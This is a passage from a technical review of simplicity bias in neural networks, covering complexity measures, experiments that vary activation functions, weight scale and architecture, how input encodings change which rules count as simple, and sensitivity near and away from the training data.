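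Measures that work on small networks may also fail on large trained ones. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that average sensitivity is a poor measure of simplicity for language models. The measure is hard to extend from bits to real numbers. Every input token also had some influence on the output of the models studied, so they look sensitive even though they are simple in other respects.

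Teney and colleagues warn against relying on a single number. Their greyscale pictures show that each activation function produces its own recognizable patterns, and the scores don't capture the differences. They write that matching the complexity an architecture prefers to that of the task is helpful but not sufficient, because some activations tuned to the right level still failed to learn the task.

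## Training experiments that change the activation function, weight scale or architecture

Random networks show which functions an architecture makes likely, but training could still produce different ones. To test this, researchers keep the task fixed, change one part of the network, and check whether training produces a different kind of function. If all neural networks prefer simple functions, the preference should remain after such changes.

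### Networks that use only the simplest input

The preference for simple functions once looked universal and extreme. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several inputs each predict the label perfectly, but by rules of different complexity. They measured an input's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces that a classifier needs to get the best possible accuracy from that input alone. A linear input, with one class above zero and the other below, needs one piece. A k-slab input, in which the two classes alternate over k separate intervals, needs k − 1.

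One dataset has 50 inputs, of which one is linear and 49 are 5-slabs. To see which inputs a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled an input's values among the test examples, which breaks its connection to the label. Shuffling the linear input reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 slabs left its answers unchanged and barely changed its confidence. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. Networks trained without the linear input learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy.

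The bias can also reduce accuracy. In another dataset, the linear input predicts the label only 95% of the time, while every 7-slab input predicts it perfectly. Fully connected networks still used only the linear input and got about 95% of new examples right. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay didn't help.

Shah and colleagues then joined pictures of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset to photographs of cars and trucks from CIFAR-10. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. Shah and colleagues did not count straight pieces in this experiment, but treated the digit as the simple input by analogy with the linear input. That judgement seems reasonable.

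Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, prove a more general result for very wide networks. Suppose one input separates the classes linearly and the others can do so only nonlinearly. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, the network depends only on the linear input, however many other inputs there are.

But they say a network has simplicity bias if its output depends on only a few weighted sums of the inputs, even though the rest of the input would also have been enough to classify well. By that definition, a network that used a single 7-slab input would be as simple as one that used the linear input. Parity would be simple too, because it depends only on the sum of the bits.

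### Changing the activation function

Shah and colleagues report the same behaviour with other activation functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues found tasks where the activation function made a large difference. In one task, the network receives a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label is 1 if the remainder when their sum is divided by M is at most M/2. As the sum grows, the label switches twice in every M steps, so a smaller M gives a higher-frequency rule.

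A ReLU network learned the rule for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, it fitted the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Teney and colleagues then tried tanh (S-shaped), Gaussian (bell-shaped) and sine activations, and multiplied the input to each activation by a constant, the prefactor, which raises the complexity of random networks with these activations. Some of the networks learned all three rules with a well-chosen prefactor, and the best prefactor was larger for higher-frequency rules.

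Another task pairs a handwritten digit with a band of colour. The network has to predict a number that, in the training data, is proportional to both the digit and the strength of the colour. Networks with a small prefactor relied on the colour. Accuracy on the digit was highest with an intermediate prefactor and fell with a larger one.

Based on these results, Teney and colleagues propose that every architecture has a preferred complexity, and that training raises or lowers this complexity without changing how the architectures rank. They state formally that the architecture whose trained complexity is closer to that of the target rule always generalizes better. This claim is too strong, because they also observe that matching the target's complexity is not enough for good generalization.

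In their 2025 paper, Teney and colleagues measure complexity by total variation. They add up the size of every change in the network's output along a straight line between two training examples, then average over many such lines. An output that rises steadily from 0 to 1 has a total variation of 1. If it rises to 1, falls to 0 and rises to 1 again, the total is 3.

The method represents an activation function as about 50 points joined by straight segments. An inner loop trains a network with the activation fixed, and an outer loop adjusts the points to improve accuracy on held-out data. Each round starts from new random weights so that the activation works for more than one network.

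On image classification, a search for activation functions that started from ReLU ended near GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use. A search that started from a flat line found wave-shaped activations that did equally well. Teney and colleagues then kept the same images and correct answers but asked networks to output the class number directly (regression) instead of a score for each class. ReLU networks now did clearly worse. The learned activations were irregular, and networks with them were more complex and more accurate. Whether a bias towards simplicity helps can therefore depend on the form of the output.

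Teney and colleagues also tested 16 tabular datasets, where decision trees usually beat neural networks. Learned activations closed the gap, and a separate learned function for each column sometimes beat the trees. Accuracy peaked at low complexity on some datasets and at high complexity on others. On an electricity dataset, they also moved the trained weights in random directions. The functions around the most accurate network were much more complex than those around the ReLU network. They were also more complex than that network's trained function, so training ended at a relatively simple function even in an architecture where complex functions are common.

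Teney and colleagues gave the most direct reply to Shah and colleagues, using nearly the same data. They made collages of a digit and a photograph, each of which predicts the label, this time with ten classes. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digit, and its accuracy on the photograph was no better than the 10% expected by chance. They then learned one activation function that favours the digit and another that favours the photograph. Changing the activation function alone shifted which of the two the network relied on.

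The experiment shows that the activation can shift the preference, but with two caveats. The outer loop chose the activation that favours photographs by using validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label, so this choice used information that the ambiguous training images don't contain. Some pull towards the digit also remained, because with enough training the networks went back to relying mainly on it.

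### Changing the scale of the weights

Multiplying all the weights and biases of a tanh network by a constant has the same effect as a prefactor on the input to each tanh. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, varied the weight scale to weaken simplicity bias while keeping the architecture fixed. They trained ten-layer tanh networks on rules with seven input bits, drawing the starting weights from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation between 1 and 8. Larger standard deviations push the network into the chaotic region.

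Mingard and colleagues trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. They repeated this with 1,000 sets of starting weights and scored the learned functions by Lempel-Ziv complexity. When the starting weights had a standard deviation of 1, the most common learned function was usually simpler than the true rule. When it was 8, the learned functions were usually more complex than the true rule, and the networks made many more errors on simple rules. Networks with either standard deviation did badly on very complex rules.

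The networks with large weights were still biased toward individual simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that random weights with a standard deviation of 8 produce each of the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as often as the average function. But the average function has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each of the simplest functions appears only about three times in 10¹⁴ draws.

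The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. When the weights have a standard deviation of 1, the probability of each function roughly halves with each extra bit, so random draws spread almost evenly over the levels of complexity. With a standard deviation of 8, the probability falls too slowly to offset the growing number of functions, and nearly all draws are complex. Both networks favor individual simple functions over individual complex ones, but only the network with a standard deviation of 1 generalized well on simple rules.

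Mingard and colleagues could also predict where training would end. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the probability that a random network has that complexity by

(1 − ε)ᵐ

where ε is the error rate of the most accurate functions at that level and m is the number of training examples. This is the chance that such a function fits all the examples. A function that is wrong on 5% of inputs, for instance, fits 64 random examples about 4% of the time. The predictions matched the trained networks well at both weight scales, which supports the volume hypothesis, at least for rules on seven bits.

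The pattern was similar on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the researchers measured complexity with the critical sample ratio instead of Lempel-Ziv complexity. Tanh networks classified new images less accurately when they had larger starting weights or more layers, and the networks with small weights lost much of their advantage when the researchers scrambled a quarter or half of the labels. Weight scale again hardly affected random ReLU networks, so its effect depends on the activation function.

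In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues tested whether a network that starts out computing a complex function also ends up computing one. They started training from weights that computed a complex function, in an architecture that favours simple ones, and the trained networks didn't compute complex functions. They conclude that the complexity of the starting function doesn't cause the complexity of the final one, and that both depend on the architecture.

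The scale of the starting weights may also affect grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to do well on new data only much later. The scale helps determine whether a network trains in the rich regime, where its units change a lot, or the lazy regime, where its weights hardly move and it keeps roughly the features it started with. Morwani and colleagues prove their main theorem for the rich regime and only a narrower result for the lazy one.

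Teney and colleagues (2025) cite research by Kumar and colleagues that links grokking to a mismatch between a network's initial features and the rule it has to learn. If that is right, an initial weight scale that keeps those features in place for longer should delay generalization. Teney and colleagues changed the activation function and not the weight scale, so they didn't test this directly.

The results support the idea of a mismatch. On addition modulo 27, a network with a learned, wave-like activation converged about ten times faster than a ReLU network, and the delay almost disappeared. A single activation learned on 22 arithmetic tasks at once reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. However, some networks with learned activations got worse with further training, while ReLU networks that had generalized stayed accurate. A short program can compute modular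 addition, but the function has a high frequency, so ReLU networks' slow learning on it fits a preference for low frequency better than a preference for short programs.

### Transformers, recurrent networks and plain networks

According to *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers trained on Boolean rules learn functions with lower sensitivity than those learned by LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network. Architecture therefore affects how strongly a network prefers simple functions when simplicity is measured by sensitivity.

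*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared small transformers with fully connected networks on parity rules. Each rule returns the parity of half of its d input bits, and the network has to learn which half. Both kinds of network learned the 16-bit rule from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs, and gave correct answers on new inputs.

Paren counts this as simplicity bias because the networks could have memorized the examples instead, but that conclusion depends on the complexity measure. A function that memorizes the data returns the correct answer on the 8,000 training examples and 0 on every other input. It returns 1 on only about 6% of inputs, so its average sensitivity is below 2, while the true rule's is 8. Its entropy is also lower. The networks therefore learned the more complex function by these two measures but the simpler one by program length, because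 a program for the parity needs only a list of eight bits, while one for the memorizing function needs a list of thousands of inputs.

With 80,000 examples and 10,000 training steps, the fully connected network learned parities on up to 22 bits, but a transformer got only 50.6% of its training examples right on 18 bits. The transformer's failure was mostly due to too few steps, since it got everything right with 100,000. But it still learned more slowly when the data was more varied. On 22 bits, with the number of steps proportional to the number of examples, its training accuracy was 90.4% with 24,000 examples and 77.1% with 240,000.

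When Paren replaced some training labels with wrong ones, the transformers lost less accuracy than the fully connected networks, which tended to memorize the wrong labels. Paren attributes this to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. The experiment can't establish that, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and were trained with weight decay and dropout (which switches off random units during training). Both are standard ways to prevent memorization, and the fully connected networks were trained with neither. Paren acknowledges that the results reflect these choices as well as the architecture.

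*Trapped by simplicity* describes a different kind of noise, in the inputs. LSTMs generally failed to learn Boolean rules from noisy inputs, and transformers learned some rules but not others. For parity, the effect of input noise is easy to calculate. If each bit flips with probability ν, the parity of k noisy bits is still correct with probability

½ · (1 + (1 − 2ν)ᵏ)

At ν = 5%, this is 90.5% for two bits and 71.5% for eight, so the same noise affects a more sensitive rule more. The paper argues that preferring low sensitivity makes transformers fundamentally worse at learning from noisy inputs, and that a model with the opposite preference might succeed. The LSTMs, which prefer low sensitivity less strongly, did no better, so this part of the argument still needs an experiment.

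### Whether the measures explain the disagreement

Shah and colleagues found an extreme simplicity bias across architectures, and Teney and colleagues found that the activation function can remove or redirect it. Their use of different measures explains little of the disagreement, because the count of straight pieces and the frequency measure put the remainder tasks in the same order. For two numbers between 0 and 15, the remainder rules with M = 10, 7 and 4 are 7-slab, 9-slab and 15-slab functions of the sum. Total variation is even closer to the piece count. Along a single input, a k-slab rule with outputs 0 and 1 switches k − 1 times, so its total variation and its number of pieces are both k − 1.

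Both groups also found that ReLU networks used only the digit in both sets of collages. Their results differ mainly because Shah and colleagues tested standard designs, while Teney and colleagues searched for activations that would behave differently. The 2025 results are compatible with the claim that commonly used networks prefer simple functions, but not with the claim that all neural networks do.

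Shah and colleagues scored the complexity of the available inputs before training, while Teney and colleagues scored the complexity of the learned function. Shah and colleagues' shuffling test showed which input the network used, but not how smooth the learned function was. A network could use only the simplest input and still compute a jagged function of it between the training examples.

Paren lists several rival definitions of simplicity and expects them to correlate closely outside specially constructed functions. An experiment that separates them therefore needs constructed functions. Suppose an input's range has 64 equal cells. One rule returns 1 in a single cell near the middle, and another has eight equal stripes that alternate between 0 and 1. By the frequency formula in *Neural Redshift*, applied to one input, the scores are:

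| | One narrow stripe | Eight equal stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight pieces | 2 | 7 |
| Average frequency | 16 | about 5.5 |

A researcher could train networks on data where one input follows the narrow-stripe rule, another follows the eight-stripe rule, and each predicts the label perfectly. Shuffling each input in turn would show which one a network uses. If ReLU networks use the narrow stripe, piece count predicts their preference better, and if they use the eight stripes, frequency does. The narrow stripe leaves less room between the classes, so the researcher would have to vary the gap between classes separately.

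Repeating the test with tanh and learned activations would test whether the preference is universal. A function-space measure ranks the two rules in the same order whichever network learns them, so if the learned rule changed with the activation, no such measure could describe a preference that all networks share. The collages already provide one such case, but it is weak because the networks drifted back to the digit with longer training.

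## How the encoding of inputs changes which functions are simple

A function-space measure gives a rule the same score no matter which network computes it. But the score can depend on the input encoding, which is how a problem's inputs are turned into the numbers a network receives. Encoding the same information differently can therefore change which rule counts as simple.

### Replacing bits with running parities

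Take the four-bit inputs x₁ to x₄ and replace each bit with the parity of all the bits up to and including it:

y₁ = x₁

y₂ = x₁ ⊕ x₂

y₃ = x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃

y₄ = x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ x₄

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The input 1011, for example, becomes 1101. The change loses no information, because x₁ = y₁ and every later bit is the exclusive or of two neighbouring y's, as in x₄ = y₃ ⊕ y₄.

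Parity of the original bits is now the single bit y₄, so its average sensitivity is 1 instead of 4. The last bit, x₄, used to be as simple as the first bit, and it is now a two-bit parity. The scores in the new encoding are:

| Scores on the y bits | First bit | Last bit (x₄) | AND | Parity | Random table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output entropy (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Average sensitivity | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.25 |
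| Fourier degree | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Terms in the smallest OR-of-ANDs formula | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Linearly separable | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

All of AND's scores stay the same. AND returns 1 only on the input 1111, which becomes 1010 in the new encoding, so the re-encoded function is still an AND, but with two of its input bits negated.

The reversal matters when both rules fit the training data. Suppose the training set contains only the eight inputs with y₃ = 0. On those inputs x₄ equals y₄, so the last-bit rule and parity give the same answers. A learner that picks the fitting rule with the lowest Fourier degree returns the last bit if it receives the x bits, and parity if it receives the y bits. The other eight inputs have y₃ = 1, so the two rules, and therefore the two learners, give opposite answers on all of them.

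### Which measures survive recoding

A one-to-one recoding of the inputs only rearranges the rows of a rule's truth table. It doesn't change output entropy, which depends only on how many 1s the table contains. Any measure that no recoding can change must also depend only on the number of 1s, because if two rules have equally many 1s, some recoding turns one into the other.

Average sensitivity depends on which inputs are neighbours. Of the about 21 trillion one-to-one recodings of the 16 four-bit inputs, only 384 leave the average sensitivity of every rule unchanged. These 384 reorder the bits, flip some of them, or both. They also preserve Fourier degree, formula size and linear separability, which other recodings can change.

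A given recoding of the inputs changes program length by at most a constant, as a change of programming language does. In Python, `i^i>>1` turns the y bits back into the x bits for inputs of any length, and a short loop does the reverse. On four bits the constant is as large as the differences between rules (parity drops from 10 characters to 3, with `i&1`), but it is negligible next to the length of a program for a random table on 20 bits. If a random table happens to have equally many 0s and 1s, some recoding turns it into the first-bit rule, but describing that recoding takes about as much information as the table itself. That description adds to program length but has no effect on average sensitivity.

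Lempel-Ziv complexity also depends on the order in which the inputs are listed. Valle Pérez and colleagues say the effect is negligible when the order is simple, like the numerical order they use.

Parity is a counterexample. Sorting the inputs by their y bits gives a Gray code, in which each input differs from the one before it in a single bit: 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. This order is easy to describe, and it turns parity's outputs into 01010101. For seven bits, parity's score falls from 91 to 21, the same as the first-bit rule's. The last-bit rule's outputs become 01100110…, and its score rises from 21 to 28. A typical random table scores about 140 in either order, so Valle Pérez and colleagues are probably right about most functions, but some of the most regular functions are exceptions.

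### Encodings in quantum neural networks

Mingard and colleagues found that merely encoding inputs as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1 can remove a random perceptron's preference for low entropy. The effect is larger in quantum neural networks, which have a fixed circuit that encodes the input as a quantum state, a second circuit with adjustable parameters, and a measurement that produces the output. In a 2024 study with five input bits, Pointing changed the encoding circuit and drew 100,000 sets of random parameters for each version.

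| Encoding | How it represents the bits | Preference with random parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Each input string gets its own separate state | None |
| Amplitude | The bits set the sizes of the state's components | Low Lempel-Ziv complexity |
| ZZ feature map | The bits set rotation angles, in a design meant to favour parity | Low entropy, and parity |
| Random ReLU | Basis encoding, then a random layer with ReLUs | Low entropy |

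Pointing proves that basis encoding produces no bias in any circuit that can express every function. An intuitive reason is that basis encoding makes any two different inputs perpendicular, so 101 is as far from 111 as it is from 010. Under amplitude encoding, the states for 101 and 111 overlap by 82%, so the circuit tends to treat them alike.

She then looked for parameters that fitted 16 of the 32 possible inputs and tested them on the other 16. With basis encoding, the error was about 50%, the same as guessing. With amplitude encoding, the error increased with the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the target rule. The ZZ feature map did well on parity but no better than guessing on some rules with low Lempel-Ziv complexity and high entropy.

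Amplitude encoding also makes some rules impossible. With three bits it can't express parity or its opposite, and with four bits it misses at least 5,612 of the 65,536 rules. A short calculation shows why parity fails. The measured value has the same sign as a sum q(x) of products of two input bits with constant coefficients, and every such sum satisfies

q(111) = q(110) + q(101) + q(011) − q(100) − q(010) − q(001)

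Parity requires q to have one sign on inputs with a single 1 and the opposite sign on inputs with two 1s. The right-hand side then has the same sign as q on inputs with two 1s, but parity requires q(111) to have the same sign as q on inputs with a single 1.

Wadhwa, Bhowmick and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection in hybrid quantum neural networks*, reduced this kind of test to a single number, the area under the cumulative curve of Lempel-Ziv scores, and used it to rank transformers with quantum parts. On CIFAR-10, the ten variants with the strongest preference for low complexity reached test accuracies of 47.0% to 47.8%, compared with 44.2% to 45.6% for the ten with the weakest. The variants also differed in measurement, attention method and starting parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoding.

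### Sine and cosine inputs

Ordinary networks have a well-known example of the same effect. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, trained ReLU networks to take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour. Networks that received the plain coordinates produced blurred pictures. The researchers then replaced the coordinates v with values of the form

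sin(2π b·v) and cos(2π b·v)

for many randomly drawn frequencies b, and the networks learned the fine detail.

The function sin(40πx) goes up and down 20 times between x = 0 and x = 1, so it is complex when measured by average frequency or by the number of straight pieces needed to approximate it. If the network receives sin(40πx) as an input, the target is a linear function of that input.

The choice of frequencies matters too. Tancik and colleagues found that low frequencies blurred the picture and very high ones produced noise between the training pixels. The sine network that Teney and colleagues built in 2024 fitted its training points but performed at chance elsewhere. This is an extreme case of the second problem. The network's first layer was fixed, so one could equally call it part of the architecture or the encoding.

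### Number formats and position labels

Arithmetic is a cleaner test because the correct rule is known and there are many ways to write the same number. In the usual notation, a transformer that adds two numbers has to write the leading digit first, and that digit can depend on the last digits of the inputs (555 + 444 = 999, but 555 + 445 = 1000). If the transformer writes the answer in reverse, each new digit depends only on one column and the carry from the previous column.

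A transformer also needs labels that give the position of each digit. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) gave the same label to all digits in the same column. In 653 + 049 = 2070, where the answer 0702 is written in reverse, the 3, the 9 and the 2 share a label. Small transformers trained on numbers of up to 30 digits then added 200-digit numbers with a median accuracy above 95%. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) used a similar idea and reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums after training on at most 20 digits. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) extended column labels to sums of many numbers by letting the model write out intermediate steps. Models that used the same steps without position labels failed completely at adding 13 numbers of 13 digits each.

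The best format also depended on the network. Cho and colleagues found that one-layer models did almost perfectly with reversed, zero-padded numbers. Six-layer models did better than one-layer models on ordinary numbers but slightly worse on the reversed, padded ones. They suggest that the larger models learned a shortcut, but they didn't test this.

Later results limit how much a good format explains. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a one-layer transformer on every two-digit sum. It got 92% of them right, but only 0.08% when each number had an extra leading zero, as in 049+007=0056. Simplified versions of the column labels didn't help. Training on both layouts raised accuracy on the longer one to 44%. According to *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), small transformers learn the digits of a sum in a different order from the one people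 use, whether or not the answer is written in reverse.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared nine kinds of position label on a range of tasks, training on inputs of up to 32 symbols and testing on up to 256. Different tasks needed different labels, and no combination of label and model size solved parity or binary addition. Labeling each bit's position doesn't make parity any less sensitive to each bit. Running parities, where yₖ is the parity of the first k bits, would remove that difficulty. A model that writes them out one at a time needs only a two-bit parity at each step, since yₖ = yₖ₋₁ ⊕ xₖ.

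The numeral base has the most predictable effect. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained transformers on one step of the Collatz map, which halves even numbers and turns an odd n into 3n + 1. To compute 3n + 1 in base b, one works up from the lowest digit, adding a carry c of 0, 1 or 2 to 3d for each digit d. The next carry is the whole part of (3d + c)/b. In base 6, 3d is always 0 or 3 more than a multiple of 6, so c never changes the next carry. In base 8 it can. For example, when d = 5, the next carry is 1 if c = 0 (15/8) and 2 if c = 1 (16/8). A change in the lowest digit can therefore affect every higher digit of the result in base 8, but only the next digit in base 6.

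Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted before training that bases divisible by 3 would need fewer examples. The average number of training integers needed for 90% accuracy on new ones, over two runs per base, was:

| Base | 6 | 12 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training integers | 410 | 1,700 | 2,000 | 5,500 | 6,200 | 7,300 |

Input length doesn't explain this order, since numbers are longer in base 6 than in base 8. When Gomezjurado Gonzalez replaced 3n + 1 with 5n + 1, the bases divisible by 5 became easy, and bases 6 and 12 became as hard as 8 and 16. So which bases are easy depends on the rule. The carry argument doesn't explain why base 6 needs so many fewer integers than base 12 or 24. All six bases reached full accuracy with enough data.

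Some features of a rule seem to matter in every base. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, used a harder task, the long Collatz step, which applies (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even and then halves it until it is odd, so 7 becomes 11, 17, 26 and finally 13. They trained a model in each base from 2 to 57 on about 300 million examples. Accuracy ranged from 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32 to 25% in base 3. Yet all the models learned the same groups of inputs in the same order, which was determined by the number of steps and started with numbers that need one application of (3n + 1)/2 and one halving. The base determined how far along this order a model got.

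### Whether natural encodings are enough

A claim that a network preferred the simpler rule is incomplete unless it specifies the input encoding. For example, in the slab datasets of Shah and colleagues, networks used a linear input and ignored inputs whose classes alternate over several intervals. Rearranging the intervals of one of the ignored inputs so that all of one class comes first would make that input linear without changing the information it carries.

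A defender of simplicity bias can reply that nobody encodes data this way. Pixels record brightness, so a small change in a pixel's value means a small change in the scene, and text and sound have ordinary formats too. If these natural encodings form a narrow class in which short programs convert one into another, then the length of the shortest program for a function hardly depends on which encoding is used. This reply fits Charton and Narayanan's finding that 56 encodings of the same numbers gave the same order of difficulty.

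The reply is fairly strong for program length but weak for sensitivity, frequency and formula size. Converting between running parities and ordinary bits takes six characters of Python, yet it reverses the ranking of parity and the last bit by those three measures. Bases 6 and 8 are both natural, but one needed 15 times as many examples as the other. The usual order of digits is also natural, but small transformers do better with the reverse.

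Natural formats also differ between kinds of data. Teney and colleagues (2025) found that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks suited images but was a poor fit for many tables, where each column has its own units and a small change in a number may matter a lot or not at all.

Engineers try several encodings and keep the ones from which networks learn well, as the work on addition shows. So when a network learns the right rule from a well-chosen format, its success partly reflects the engineer's choice.

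## Complexity on the data and complexity over the whole input space

Even with a single input encoding, a complexity score depends on which inputs it covers, and training data usually occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs. Suppose that in a four-bit problem every training input has the form (x₁, 0, b, b), so the second bit is always 0 and the last two bits are equal. The only such inputs are 0000, 0011, 1000 and 1011. Parity equals x₁ on all of them, because the two equal bits cancel out. Parity and the first-bit rule are therefore the same function on the training data, although they differ on 8 of the 16 possible inputs.

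Their average sensitivity depends on which inputs and which bit changes a researcher includes:

| Inputs and changes included | First bit | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 inputs, every one-bit change | 1 | 4 |
| The four data inputs, every one-bit change | 1 | 4 |
| The four data inputs, only changes that lead to another data input | 1 | 1 |

Program length has the same problem. The Python expression `i>7` computes the first bit on every input, and it also computes parity on inputs in the data. Another 4,094 four-bit rules give the same outputs as these two on the data, though this count isn't evidence that networks overfit.

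### Where researchers evaluate a network

A regular grid, like the 64-by-64 one in *Neural Redshift*, covers the input space evenly but is practical only when the network has few inputs. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so a grid with only two values per pixel would have 2⁷⁸⁴ points. A grid can also miss details narrower than its spacing.

Complexity can be measured on random inputs in any number of dimensions, but these inputs almost never resemble the data. If the data are 20-bit inputs that follow a pattern like the one above, with x₁, a 0 and nine pairs of equal bits, only one random input in 1,024 fits the pattern. An image with random pixels looks like static, so a complexity score computed on such images describes how the network behaves on inputs it is unlikely to be given.

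Lines between training points stay closer to the data. Teney and colleagues measured total variation along these lines, and Zhang and colleagues measured polynomial degree. But the middle of a line between two photographs is a blend of both, not a realistic photograph. And if the data lie in a flat subspace, every line between data points lies in it too, so complexity measured along these lines gives no information about the function outside that subspace.

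A function's outputs at the data points matter most for accuracy on similar data, but they don't show how the function behaves between those points. The slope at a data point, or the number of bit flips there that change the output, gives some information about the function nearby. This distinguishes parity from the first-bit rule in the table because most of the flips produce inputs outside the data.

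### Sensitivity near and far from training points

*Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) uses the functions x³·sin(x) and x to illustrate that which function looks more complex can depend on the range of inputs. Over a wide range, x³·sin(x) looks much more complex than x. Between −0.01 and 0.01, it never exceeds 0.00000001, so it looks like a constant, while x is still a sloping line.

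To see whether trained networks behave differently near their data, they trained a ReLU network with 20 layers of 200 units on MNIST, repeated this 128 times, and moved the input along three kinds of closed path:

- a random ellipse, which is extremely unlikely to pass near any real digit
- an ellipse through three training digits of different classes
- an ellipse through three training digits of the same class, which should stay closer to realistic digits

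On average, points on the random ellipses were as far from zero as the training digits, so the overall size of the inputs can't explain a difference between the paths.

Novak and colleagues measured two kinds of sensitivity at about a million points on each path. The Jacobian norm combines the slopes of all the class probabilities pᵢ with respect to all the pixels xⱼ:

‖J(x)‖ = √( Σ (∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ)² )

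The transition count is the number of ReLU units that switch on or off between one point and the next. The network is linear as long as no unit switches, so the count is a rough measure of how much the function bends.

Both measures stayed about level along the random ellipses, but along the ellipses through training digits they fell sharply near each digit. They were higher between digits of different classes than between digits of the same class, where the output doesn't need to change. In a separate 15-layer network, Novak and colleagues plotted where the units of the last hidden layer switch on a plane through three training points. After training, there were few switches near those points.

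Part of the drop in the Jacobian norm probably comes from the network's confidence. With two classes, the slope of a class probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the score that the network converts into the probability. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. A network that fits its training digits perfectly is usually confident near them, so the Jacobian norm can fall there even if the slope of the score stays the same. Confidence can't explain the drop in transitions, which don't depend on the probabilities.

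The transition count has a different weakness in that it isn't a function-space measure. A hidden unit with an outgoing weight of 0 adds to the count whenever it switches, even though it has no effect on the function. Across 2,160 networks of many sizes that all fitted the CIFAR-10 training photographs perfectly, the count generally did not track the generalization gap. Novak and colleagues point out that the count depends strongly on the number of units.

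### Slopes that the data leave undetermined

The results on MNIST are observations about one kind of network. A simple case shows exactly why a function can behave differently off the data. He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, consider a linear model w₁x + w₂y and training examples in which y is always 0. The training error doesn't depend on w₂, so gradient descent never changes it. If the true rule is 2x and w₂ starts at 0.3, training ends at 2x + 0.3y. The slope off the data is whatever it was at the start. (Weight decay would shrink it towards 0.)

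A little noise in y makes w₂ trainable, but it can also make the problem worse. Suppose y is random noise of size σ and the true answers are a nonlinear function of x alone. With N examples, the best-fitting w₂ has a size of about 1/(σ√N). For σ = 0.01, that is about 1 with 10,000 examples and 0.1 with a million. Gradient descent takes time proportional to 1/σ² to reach this value.

He et al. prove that in ReLU networks, too, the slope off the data depends on the starting values of weights that training can't change. In their experiments, noise reduced this slope, but this took much more data in ReLU networks than in linear ones. They also describe a trade-off in which deliberately adding noise makes a network more stable away from the data but less accurate on it.

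Real data rarely lie exactly in a flat subspace, but a ReLU network can still have many linear regions that contain no training point. Loukas, Poiitis and Jegelka (2021), in *What training reveals about neural network complexity*, ask when the slopes at the training points limit the slopes in these empty regions. The slope in a region is the sum, over all active paths from input to output, of the product of the weights on each path. A path is active if all its units are on. Suppose the active paths in an empty region are those of one training point together with those of another, with no path in both sets. The slope there is then the sum of the two points' slopes, so its size is at most the sum of their sizes. If the region combines the paths of k training points in this way, the size of its slope is at most k times the largest slope size among those points.

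Loukas and colleagues estimate the slopes at training points from how much the first-layer biases change during training. In a one-unit network v · max(0, wx + b), the slope with respect to x is w times the slope with respect to b, and gradient descent changes b in proportion to the slope with respect to b. Larger bias updates therefore mean a steeper function near the data, after allowing for the learning rate and the size of the error. When they trained networks to tell dogs from airplanes, the biases moved farther if more of the training labels were scrambled.

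The theorem gives a limit for an empty region only if adding and subtracting the path sets of training points can produce that region's path set. Covering every possible region requires at least as many training points as there are paths through the hidden layers, which is a million for three layers of 100 units and a trillion for six. Training with dropout allows a weaker condition, because switching off random units gives information about smaller sets of paths. Every path active for some input then only needs to be active for at least one training point. Even this is a strong assumption, as Loukas and colleagues acknowledge.

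### Withholding part of the input space

In small problems, researchers can directly test how a network behaves on inputs it was not trained on. They withhold part of the input space during training, then compute the trained network's output on every input.

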